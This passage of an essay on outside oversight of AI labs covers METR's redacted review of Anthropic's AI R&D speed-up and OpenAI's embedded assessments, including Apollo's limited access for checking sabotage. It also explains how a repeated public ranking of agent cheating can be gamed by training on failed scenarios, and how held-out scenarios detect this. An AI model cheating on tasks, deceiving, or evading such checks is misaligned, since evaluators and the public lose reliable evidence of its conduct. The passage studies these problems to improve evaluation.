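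METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

Through that access, the public still learned that Anthropic's published wording was more confident than its private analysis. In August, the company's public risk report had said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and accepted that the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe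 was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check METR's judgment, just as outside researchers can't fully check the Fed's results without the banks' confidential loan data.

OpenAI made narrower agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the assessors publish their own findings within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to exploit the scoring. This review is closer to an audit of the Fed's models than to a stress test of a bank. It could be especially useful because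 outsiders rarely see those tests.

Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise. In December, Apollo said that OpenAI's restrictions might prevent it from determining whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

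Apollo could say this because its agreement lets it describe the limits on its work. Every assessor should have that right. If Apollo reports in the spring that it found no sabotage, readers will need to know whether it looked everywhere it wanted to. This does little harm to a company, since an assessor can say it was refused a kind of record without revealing what the record contains.

### Public rankings that repeat

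A public ranking can give developers a reason to game a test even if no limit depends on the result. Suppose an evaluator publishes how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios and repeats the test every few months. If the scenarios are new, developers can't have trained models on them before the first round, so that round may be the most informative.

Later rounds would be easier to prepare for, and with only 25 scenarios, a small change could have a large effect on the measured rate of cheating. If each scenario counts equally, a model that always cheats in one and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4%. Its developer could bring that to zero by training the model on the scenario it failed, or on close imitations of it, but the model might still cheat just as often on other work.

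The evaluator could guard against this by adding new scenarios in each round and publishing separate cheating rates for the old and new ones. It should also run earlier models on the new scenarios to check that these are about as hard as the old ones. If a developer's latest model cheats less than its predecessor on the old scenarios but just as much on the new ones, the developer has probably fitted it to the old scenarios.
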